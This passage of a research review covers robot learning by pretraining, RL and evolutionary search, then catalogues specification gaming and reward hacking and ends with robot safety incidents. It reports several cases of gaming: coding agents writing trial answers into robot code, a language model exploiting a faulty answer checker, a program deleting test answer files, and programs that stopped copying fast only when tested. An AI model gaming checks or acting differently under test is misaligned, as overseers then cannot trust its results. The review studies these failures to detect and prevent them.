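- the number of trials, training runs and robots, with every fall and human intervention;
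- how much real data the team used, and how many controllers it tried on the robot before choosing one;
- the surface, payload, battery level, temperature and software version, and whether the tuning data included those conditions;
- for a fitted simulator, its prediction error on movements that played no part in the fit;
- the real-world result of a simpler method, such as moderate randomisation;
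- a repeat of the test after weeks of use, to measure the effect of wear.

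## General-purpose robots: evolutionary search compared with large-scale pretraining

Most of the robots described so far learned one task or a few related ones. Researchers disagree about how to build a robot that can work in any home. Some want to train one large model on recordings of human activity and then improve it with RL. Others want to use an open-ended search that generates its own training, or to have language models write and evolve the robot's software.

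### The rival proposals

Kyle Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to repeat the history of language models. Those models first learned to imitate text from the web, then text that companies had selected or paid experts to write. They were then trained with RL on problems with checkable answers, which corrected habits that imitation had encouraged, such as guessing confidently. Vedder places robot learning somewhere between the two imitation stages. Because imitation alone won't make robots reliable, and people can't keep correcting a model by hand for every new task, Vedder proposes "real to sim to real", which means copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, using RL there, and putting the improved controller back on the robot.

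The weak point in the comparison is data, because robots have no equivalent of the web. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, says that working robots could collect plenty of data, but robots need data before they can do useful work.

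In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, an approach that relies less on human data. Clune doubted that engineers could discover every component of intelligence and fit them all together, so an outer search would find the network designs, learning algorithms and training environments. The main argument for this approach is that Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence once. Clune accepted that the search would need an enormous amount of computing, and didn't insist that it be evolutionary.

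POET, which Clune and colleagues published the same year, shows the idea on a small scale. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and mutates the ground to add gaps, stumps and slopes. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An evolution strategy trains one controller per course, and POET regularly tests whether a controller from one course does better on another than that course's current controller. POET solved some courses that the same evolution strategy failed to solve from scratch. Consistent with this approach, Gupta and colleagues found that harder environments produced bodies that learned new tasks faster.

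The third proposal is to have language models do the search. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, asks whether AI should engineer the robot's software instead of controlling the robot. Lorica means jobs where the robot and its workspace stay much the same but the objects vary, such as packing groceries. RHO, whose evolved code beat the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro, is an evolutionary version of this approach. Such a system might not need a general-purpose controller to be useful in many places, as long as it can write a new specialised one quickly.

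### What pretrained robots could do by late 2026

In September 2026, the American company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controls a whole humanoid robot. Figure pretrained it on Index, a collection of videos that people record with phones and wearable cameras during their everyday activities. It then fine-tuned the model for three jobs: putting toys in a basket, folding towels and making beds.

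Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure tested the robot in 30 homes where the company had never collected data, using toys, towels and bedding absent from the fine-tuning data. Figure set the scoring rules in advance and used one unchanging set of weights per job. The robot had to finish the whole job, with a limit of one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and any safety intervention counted as a failure.

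Alexander Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), compared with 8.3% for a model with the same design and fine-tuning data but no pretraining. Because Figure changed only the pretraining, this is good evidence that video of people helps a robot in unfamiliar homes. It is weaker evidence of a general-purpose robot, because there were only three jobs and each had its own fine-tuning. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

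Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that this single model matched earlier models that the company had tuned separately with RL for laundry, espresso and box building. It also folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial two-armed robot for which nobody had collected folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try at the task with that robot.

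It can be hard to tell how new a task is to a robot. Physical Intelligence's showcase task was putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5% without human guidance and 95% with it. The company found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder looked at the public recordings and found an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very similar to the showcase task.

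Customers still have to adapt these models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces online access to the company's latest models and describes the usual procedure. Customers record demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One customer now uses a wheel loader with nobody on board to fill dump trucks in Utah. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could reuse skills across robots, carrying out tasks on a humanoid that its training data had shown only on a two-armed tabletop robot.

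General-purpose language models have begun to compete with specialised robot models. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, an account of a robot-learning conference in November 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two robot arms. Many specialist models scored far lower. Vedder says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training because its pretraining included first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots.

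Even so, ChinaTalk concludes that general-purpose robots are a long way off. Unfamiliar conditions still cause large drops in performance. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) tested four fine-tuned models on 44 simulated tasks, and the best fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in new ones. Epoch AI's 2026 review of robot manipulation warns against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does, because most demonstrations use robots tuned for one task in one setting.

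### FetchMan: imitation, then RL in simulation

FetchMan comes close to testing Vedder's recipe, although its scenes are computer-generated and not copies of real rooms. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using a camera on its head and another on its wrist:

1. Generate about 150,000 indoor scenes with varied textures, lighting and camera positions.
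2. Have a scripted controller fetch the bowl in each scene. The script reads exact positions from the simulator. This produced about 650 hours of demonstrations from 40 hours of GPU time.
3. Train a network to imitate the script using only the camera images and the robot's own posture.
4. For RL, start eight attempts from the same position in each of 32 scenes. An attempt earns 1 if the robot lifts the bowl and 0 if it doesn't.
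5. Compare each attempt's reward R with the others from the same start, using A = (R − μ)/σ, where μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. Make the actions in attempts with positive A more likely, and repeat.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, then μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.43, so each success has A = 1.7 and each failure has A = −0.6. If all eight have the same result, the method drops the group because it contains no information.

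| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 demonstrations | 40% | not reported |
| 5,000 demonstrations, then RL | 42% at best | not reported |
| 50,000 demonstrations | 67% | not reported |
| 150,000 demonstrations | 67% | 17 of 30 |
| 150,000 demonstrations, then RL | 83% | 22 of 30 |

Tripling the demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 brought no improvement. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this to the script, which switched from walking to reaching according to an internal counter that the network had no access to. The robot trained by imitation often reached for the bowl from too far away, while the RL-trained robot first walked close enough. This supports Vedder, but the limit may be specific to scripted demonstrations, because a person who steers the robot using its cameras has no such hidden counter.

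The real robot used no real-world training data, and its test scenes were new. Its five extra successes out of 30 could easily be due to chance. The simulated gain is more convincing, even though the researchers chose the best version of the controller using the same 100 test cases for which they report results.

RL also failed to help the controller trained on only 5,000 demonstrations. Rayyan and colleagues think this happened because too many of its groups of attempts contained only failures. But if the controller had a 40% chance of success in every scene, about 98% of groups of eight would include both successes and failures. Their explanation therefore works only if the controller almost always failed in some scenes and almost always succeeded in others.

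The 73.3% success rate applies only to fetching bowls. A version for many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation, and the team tried it on the real robot only informally. In *COWBOY*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) handle more variety with a wheeled robot. They trained three grasping controllers with RL in simulation, one for each type of grasp, and then trained a single vision-based network to imitate all three. The robot picked up hundreds of different objects from real shelves, drawers and cluttered tables.

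### Brooks's doubts about dexterity

Roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay that the humanoids of the time would not learn dexterity. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match. Companies were training humanoids mainly on video, which records no touch. Brooks added that speech and image recognition had relied on decades of work on how to capture the right data, and that no comparable tradition exists for touch.

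Helix 2.5 counts against the strongest version of this argument, since pretraining on video made the robot far better at manual tasks. But collecting toys and folding towels require little control of force. Figure has also added touch sensing. *Introducing Helix 02* describes new fingertip sensors and palm cameras, and *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the sensors can detect a force of three grams. DexSim2Real's four-fingered hand did somewhat worse without touch, so touch helped but was not essential. None of these results comes close to human dexterity, which was Brooks's standard.

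If video lacks information about touch, a robot could get it through trial and error, by sensing contact with its fingers as it practises. This is an argument for RL and evolutionary search over imitation. But most of the practice would take place in simulators, which are least accurate at modelling contact.

### What a population costs

The main argument against evolving large models is the cost of training them. A search that needs 1,500 training runs is affordable when each run takes minutes on one GPU. If each were a pretraining run costing a hypothetical $10 million, the search would cost $15 billion. Fox reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing, possibly rising to more than $6 billion.

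A company could also spend the money on a single larger run. Fox says that Helix 2.5 improved consistently as Figure added data from Index, so the company has a fairly safe alternative to a population. Figure also has plenty of data. Levi reports that Index grows by 35 minutes of video per second. At that rate, it adds 3,500 hours, the size of the largest open robot dataset, every 100 minutes. This comparison overstates Figure's advantage, since video of people contains no robot actions.

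Evolutionary search can avoid repeating the pretraining if all the candidates share one pretrained model. They can differ only in a small adapter, in a program, or in slight variations of a movement, as in the AgiBot experiment with an evolution strategy. Another option is to search with small models and apply the winning method to a large one, but this can reject methods that would work at larger scale. Anyone who had tested FetchMan's RL method only on the version with 5,000 demonstrations would have rejected it, yet the same method added 16 points with 150,000.

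Testing also takes many trials. To reliably distinguish a controller that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 56% of the time, a team needs about 2,400 trials of each, nearly six times as many as Figure ran in its 30 homes. A search over good controllers therefore has to do most of its testing in simulation, and the simulator has to rank the candidates correctly. X Square Robot found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a single model. This suggests that the simulator can show which tasks are harder, but not necessarily which of two models is better. FetchMan with a different vision network still succeeded 42% of the time in simulation but failed all ten attempts to fetch the real bowl.

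### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

Supporters of search argue that imitation limits a robot to what people have shown it, and there is good evidence that trial and error can go further. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid entirely in simulation to open doors, and it finished up to 31.7% faster than people controlling the robot remotely. Petrenko's simulated hand learned to put an object down, turn it on the table and pick it up again.

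Gradient-based RL found the first of these strategies, and a combination of RL and population-based training found the second. So the argument supports trial and error over pure imitation, but not evolution over RL. The case for evolution is stronger where gradual improvement gets stuck and solving one problem unexpectedly helps solve another. POET's courses are an example, although its walker was a simple two-dimensional figure. To make the same case for household robots, researchers would need to show that a robot can learn a job by first learning other jobs that a planner would not have chosen as practice.

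Pretraining can limit the search, but it can also make it easier. A humanoid with a random controller will almost never pick up a bowl, so evolution would probably have to start from a controller that already succeeds fairly often, as FetchMan's RL did.

### Scoring household work

Search also needs a fitness measure. Figure's rules show that people can write one for a specific job. A towel counts as folded if its four corners are within an inch of each other, and a bed counts as made if the pillows and both corners of the duvet are in its top third and the fabric is smooth. A simulator could compute most of these measures.

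Fitness is harder to define for a task like "tidy the kitchen". Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, points out that an instruction to put away the groceries doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the owner likes the jars arranged. Two households could want opposite results, so no single fitness function is right for both. Paxton prefers to show the robot one demonstration. This could also help define fitness, for example as a score for how closely the robot's final arrangement matches the demonstrated one, but someone still has to decide which details matter.

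A further problem with open-ended search is that it must invent a score for each task it invents. In OMNI-EPIC, later work from Clune's group published in 2024, a language model proposes tasks that seem new and interesting and writes code for the simulated scene and the reward, and RL trains the robot. Clune's route therefore depends on pretraining too, and a task's score is only as good as the model's code. Evolved rewards have already produced controllers that scored well but moved badly, and with invented tasks there may be nobody who has thought about what a good result would be.

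### A route of its own, or a tool?

Vedder describes the improvement that RL brings to language models as "outcome-based natural selection". This is a metaphor, since the method adjusts one model with gradients and has no population, but it shows how close Vedder's position is to Clune's. Both expect imitation to be insufficient and want robots to learn from the results of their own actions. They disagree about how much people should design. Vedder would have people choose the model, the RL algorithm and the real scenes, while Clune would eventually leave all of these to a search.

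As of late 2026, the evidence is stronger for evolutionary search as a supporting tool than as the main way to build general-purpose robots. The most general robots, such as those running Helix 2.5 and π0.7, get their range of abilities mainly from pretraining. On real robots, evolutionary search has achieved most when it adjusted something small or worked alongside another method, as in simulator calibration and the fine-tuning of a VLA. It would also suit the procedure that Physical Intelligence recommends to its customers, in which people decide after each test what data to record next. A search could propose and test several data mixtures at once.

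None of this refutes Clune's argument, which is about what would happen if the approach were given far more computing than anyone has yet used for it. But biological evolution is a limited guide to the resources this would require, because it tested organisms in the real world, in parallel and over billions of years, and needed no simulator.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether evolution adds anything to a pretrained robot, a team could start several groups from the same model and give each the same additional budget. One group would spend it on more pretraining, one on gradient-based RL, one on evolutionary search, and one on RL and evolution together. The groups would need to share:

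- the robot, its sensors and any prewritten functions;
- the total cost, including discarded candidates, language-model fees and the people who record data;
- the number of real trials available for choosing between candidates;
- a set of test homes, objects and jobs that played no part in training or selection;
- the number of independent training runs, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result.

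Existing comparisons meet some of these conditions. Tcheng and Zhu tested CMA-ES and gradient-based RL with the same VLA on the same tasks, but they gave CMA-ES more episodes and ran everything in simulation. RHO and π0.5 were tested on the same benchmark, but RHO also had prewritten functions, so the difference in their scores can't be attributed to evolution.

Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) offers a good test design for this comparison. The study compared pretrained robot models with models trained for a single task. It included 1,800 real-world trials in random order, run by people who didn't know which model was controlling the robot. Each model had 50 attempts per real task and condition. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks in normal conditions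 and on 10 of 16 when conditions changed. Without fine-tuning, it was no better overall than the single-task models. The study had no evolutionary group, and its statistics don't account for chance differences between training runs. Both gaps would matter in a test of evolutionary search, where picking the luckiest of many candidates can look like progress.

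## How selection exploits errors in the objective and the simulator

A search can pick the wrong candidate because of luck or because of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a candidate scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. BIRD's flailing humanoids, which earned high rewards, were an example of specification gaming. Repeating the test tends to expose a lucky score, but specification gaming can produce the same high score every time.

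### Faulty objectives and faulty simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results from evolutionary search. In some, candidates exploited a badly stated objective, such as a measure of speed that also rewards falling over. In others, they exploited a simulator fault that let them do something physically impossible. The organisers chose the accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such results occur.

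A designer can tell the two problems apart by imagining the same behaviour in a perfect simulator. A fall would still count as speed there, so the objective has to change, whereas an impossible movement would stop working, so the simulator has to be repaired. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that covers other kinds of machine learning, but they call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the simulated world together define the task.

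### Cases from digital evolution

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve creatures that walk, he defined fitness as their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. Sims solved this by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem when evolving creatures to jump. He first measured fitness as the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched these creatures, he saw that they weren't jumping. They had a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

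When Nick Cheney evolved soft robots in simulation, the search exploited a computational shortcut. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search reduced the bodies to a few cells, and during the long steps the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with an unrealistic force, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

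In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. This looked suspicious because Feldt had expected the problem to be hard, and the cause was a fault in the physics simulator. Some solutions braked with a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score to braking that would probably have destroyed a real plane.

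Anyone who watched the creatures could see Sims's and Krcah's problems. Feldt's was harder to spot because a good solution would have earned the same score. It might have gone unnoticed if the search had taken longer or the scores had been a little less impressive.

Evolving on real hardware avoids errors in the simulator but not errors in the objective. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit without capacitors that produced a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit had nearly perfect fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that its signal was unstable. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, and the signals it amplified from nearby computers stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement.

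A search can also get round a restriction the designer takes for granted. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a box around. MAP-Elites found movements that forced the fingers open by striking the box, and the gripper then held it. Disabling the gripper would therefore have failed as a safety measure.

In the damaged-hexapod project, Cully's team was similarly surprised when MAP-Elites found a gait that kept every foot off the ground. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had expected that cell of the map to stay empty because such a gait seemed impossible.

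Recent robot cases come mainly from gradient-based RL and coding agents. RHO's developers found agents writing the answers to particular trials into the robot's code. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated arm had to reach a target, and the researchers deliberately added a region where the arm could tamper with its reward by staying in place. Random movements were very unlikely to trigger the tampering, but once a target happened to lie inside the region, the gradient-based method TD3 consistently learned the exploit.

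### Why a larger search makes it worse

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true quality and an error:

S = Q + E

Let quality Q and error E be independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum, the score S, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because Q and E vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, or about 2.3.

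With 100 candidates, the winner scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of about 1.8. A search ten times larger therefore finds a better candidate, but the winner's score exceeds its true quality by more.

That calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, which may not be true of simulator faults. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a fault that adds 10 points to its score. A search with 10 candidates probably won't encounter it, but one with 10,000 almost certainly will.

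| Candidates | Winner's score, no fault | Winner's true quality, no fault | Chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault | Winner's true quality if the fault exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 1.1 |

When the fault is present, a search over 1,000 candidates produces a worse winner on average than a search over 100. If only one candidate triggers the fault, it wins regardless of its quality, so the winner's true quality is 0 on average. With 10,000 candidates, about ten trigger the fault, and the search picks the highest-scoring of those ten.

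These are one-off searches among unrelated candidates. An evolutionary search also creates new candidates from the highest-scoring ones, so the new candidates can inherit an exploit. If the number of candidates with the exploit doubled every generation, a single one would grow to more than 1,000 after ten generations.

### What fresh tests can and can't reveal

If the error comes from chance, such as an easy starting position, the team can correct it by retesting the winner with new random seeds. In the example without the fault, the best of 1,000 candidates would average about 2.3 on the new tests instead of 4.6. The team could also average each candidate's results over ten seeds during the search. The winner's score would then be about 3.4 and its true quality about 3.1, but the search would need ten times as many trials.

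New seeds don't help when every test has the same error. If the simulated floor always grips too well, a controller that depends on the extra grip will score 4.6 again.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. The poisonous objects changed every generation, so the networks couldn't inherit the answers. Yet some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last choice each time. Testing with new objects would not have revealed this if food and poison had still alternated. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

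*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model trained with GRPO, using an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. On test problems, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five training runs.

Selection can also favour candidates that behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he put each new mutant through a separate test and removed any that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Random inputs only partly solved the problem, because a program that used its faster method half the time could still pass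 by chance. Ofria finally had to measure each program's copying rate outside the test and compare it with that of its ancestors.

The test removed fast programs that showed their speed and left those that didn't, so this required no intent to deceive on the programs' part.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the reward. If the reward rises and these measures don't, the controller may be exploiting the objective. Impossible behaviour suggests a simulator bug, and a simple scripted controller can help check whether the bug is real. Comparing the reward with separate measures helps only if the measures don't share the reward's errors. A distance sensor that reads too high, for example, would inflate both the reward and the measured distance.

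### Does evolution exploit errors more than gradient learning?

Feldt's braking software suggests a reason to expect evolutionary search to exploit such errors. The overflow changed the calculated force abruptly, so no smooth slope led to it. Evolutionary search needs only one candidate that happens to trigger such a fault.

Only RL methods that calculate gradients through the simulator assume a smooth, differentiable environment, though *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) says this of gradient-based RL in general. Other RL methods can find an exploit by chance and learn to repeat it, as the simulated arm's tampering region shows.

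RL agents also find many physics bugs. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players, trained with RL, that learned to surf on boxes because they could push themselves along without touching the ground. Others removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the walls at a particular angle.

Evolution has more ways to exploit errors when it can change the body or the program. An RL algorithm that trains a fixed body can't turn it into a tower. Programs can also change or delete other files. In one experiment with GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, a candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers. Because of how the researchers had written the test, every candidate in the population then got a perfect score.

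An evolution strategy (ES) may avoid some exploits because it optimises the average score of many perturbed copies of a policy. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points in one copy out of 50 and nothing in the others, for an average of 2. A gait that earns 10 points in every copy without the exploit has a higher average, so the ES would favour it, whereas a genetic algorithm that keeps only the best candidate would keep the exploit.

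Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, offer some support for this. They fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights to give shorter answers, with a reward based only on length. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. ES didn't do this in any run, even without a penalty. Its two best settings had average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919, compared with 0.867 to 0.911 for GRPO.

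Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that GRPO is more exposed because it adds randomness at every step of an answer, which gives it many chances to find a single bad action that earns reward. They tested only one objective with an obvious exploit, using four runs per setting. A stronger penalty stopped GRPO's exploit, so the exploit isn't an unavoidable result of using gradients.

An ES can still exploit an error if the exploit works for many of the perturbed copies. Lehman and colleagues report that an ES found two bugs in the video game Q*bert. In one, the platforms blinked and the player collected points without the game moving on to the next level. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that CMA-ES trained inside a neural network that imitated the game Doom. The controller exploited errors in the imitation by moving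 in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing.

The evidence from robots is mixed. The table-tennis team suspected that ES-trained skills overfit less to the simulator but didn't test this directly. In Tcheng and Zhu's experiment, CMA-ES damaged performance on other tasks more than GRPO did, although it also lifted the objects higher.

There is no good evidence that evolutionary search in general exploits flaws in its objective more than gradient-based learning does. Methods that keep the single best candidate are probably more prone to narrow exploits than an evolution strategy that averages over many candidates. To measure the difference in robot learning, researchers could plant known faults in a simulator, some easy to trigger and some hard, and count how often each method exploits them in the same number of trials.

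### When selection acts on learners

In a nested search, the outer loop selects among robots that also learn. It compares only their results, so two robots with the same result are equally likely to survive, even if they have learned to pursue different goals.

Suppose a search selects warehouse robots by how many boxes they deliver to a loading bay, and every training warehouse has a green sign above the bay. A robot that learns to take boxes to loading bays will get the same score as one that learns to take them to green signs. The difference appears only in a warehouse where the green sign is somewhere else, such as above the fire exit, because the second robot will take the boxes there.

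Ackley and Littman (1992) studied an early version of this arrangement in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated creatures moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the creature's current situation, and its weights stayed fixed throughout the creature's life. The action network chose each move, and RL adjusted it to favour moves that improved the rating. There was no explicit fitness function. Creatures reproduced when they had enough energy, and died if they starved or a predator caught them.

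*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) summarises the results. Populations that both learned and evolved survived longest on average, closely followed by those that only learned. Populations that only evolved did much worse. In early generations, the inherited ratings of being near food varied little between creatures. Later, these ratings varied more, while the inherited tendency to approach food became more uniform.

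Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a form of the Baldwin effect. Once creatures approached food by instinct, they no longer needed an accurate rating to learn to do so, and selection for accurate ratings weakened. A later creature could therefore survive with a rating that would have taught its ancestors the wrong behaviour. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue more generally that an animal's system for judging its actions has to evolve along with those actions.

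A badly chosen reward can also make learning work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that could decide when to reproduce. When the reward depended only on energy, the agents learned to choose mating less often. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem. The mistake was in a reward the researchers had written, not in an aim that evolution had produced.

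*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. The inner alignment problem is that this objective may differ from the one that guided its training. In the warehouse example, a robot with a simple habit of turning towards green might get stuck at the first obstacle, while a mesa-optimizer could plan a route round it and deliver every box to the fire exit. The researchers described their work as speculative. The concern also applies to gradient training, which, like evolution, judges a network by its results.

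One reply is that developers can supervise the inner learning directly, which natural selection can't do. *Shard Theory*, an essay about how reinforcement shapes neural networks, notes that developers choose when a learner receives reinforcement. In most of the robot methods that combine evolution and RL, people can also read the reward, watch what the robot learns and change the reward, whereas nobody checked the ratings that Ackley and Littman's creatures inherited.

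This reply is strongest when people write the reward, but then it depends on how well they write it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a hypothetical brain-like AI, warns that shaping an AI's motivations to match a reward function very closely can lead it to exploit the function's errors. Supervision also doesn't distinguish between aims that produce the same behaviour in training. A person watching the warehouse robots would have approved of both, and could have told them apart only if they had thought of moving the green sign.

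Robot researchers have come close to studying whether evolved robots acquire an aim that differs from their fitness. The review *Learning and evolution* cites work by Nolfi and Parisi and by Floreano and Mondada for the idea that evolution can create a robot's own reinforcement or teaching signals. In *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution*, Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters (2008) repeated one of Nolfi and Parisi's experiments in simulation, with robots in light and dark rooms, and found that learning helped the robots adapt to rapid changes. But they were testing only whether learning helps evolution.

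No robot experiment appears to have shown that selection produced such an aim. To test for one, researchers could evolve learning robots in places where two goals always coincide, then separate the goals and add new obstacles. If the robots found their way around the obstacles to the wrong goal, that would be much stronger evidence of an acquired aim than if they repeated an old movement.

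## Testing learned controllers and keeping them within safe limits

A controller that exploited an error in training may only waste time, or it may injure someone. Which of these happens depends largely on the robot's mass, speed and strength, how thoroughly its developers tested it, and what stops it when it goes wrong.

### Mass, speed and falls

A simple model treats a collision as a moving mass hitting a spring. Suppose part of a robot arm with mass m hits a hand resting against a wall at speed v, and the hand has stiffness k. All the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, so the peak force is

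F = v · √(mk)

With 4 kilograms of moving mass and a stiffness of 90 newtons per millimetre, the force is 600 newtons at 1 metre per second. Halving the speed halves the force. To halve it by making the arm lighter instead, the designer would have to remove three-quarters of the moving mass.

Falling is a second hazard with legged robots. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor usually makes it safer, but a humanoid without power can fall on someone. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If an 80-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, compared with the 40 joules of kinetic energy the robot has when walking at 1 metre per second.

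Manufacturers have tried several ways to keep robots from toppling over. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it to keep the centre of mass low.

### Documented incidents

Humanoid makers told reporters they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by these robots, but there have been minor incidents. In March 2026, a humanoid at a Haidilao restaurant in California started dancing too close to a table and sent chopsticks and condiments flying. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the company blamed the robot's position, which staff had changed at a guest's request. Jacobs' *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during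 live performance* describes an employee trying to hold the robot back while apparently looking for its controls in a phone app.

In a video that spread in June 2026, a Unitree G1 performing at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother found the staff slow to react. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* says the routine was choreographed and the cause is unclear. Learned controllers may have kept both robots balanced, but none of these reports identifies learning as the cause. Keeping people further away would probably have prevented both incidents.

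A lawsuit against Figure makes more serious claims. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a US federal court in November 2025. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* lists allegations that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Futurism adds that, according to the suit, impact tests measured forces twenty times the threshold of pain. Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations are false. The allegations don't establish whether a learned controller caused the alleged malfunction.

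Conventional robots have killed people. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, which draws on reporting by the Detroit News, describes how an industrial robot arm pinned Ronald Adams against a conveyor and killed him at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism, so a person could work on the machine while the arm could still move. Nothing in the account suggests that the arm used a learned controller.

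### What a clean test record proves

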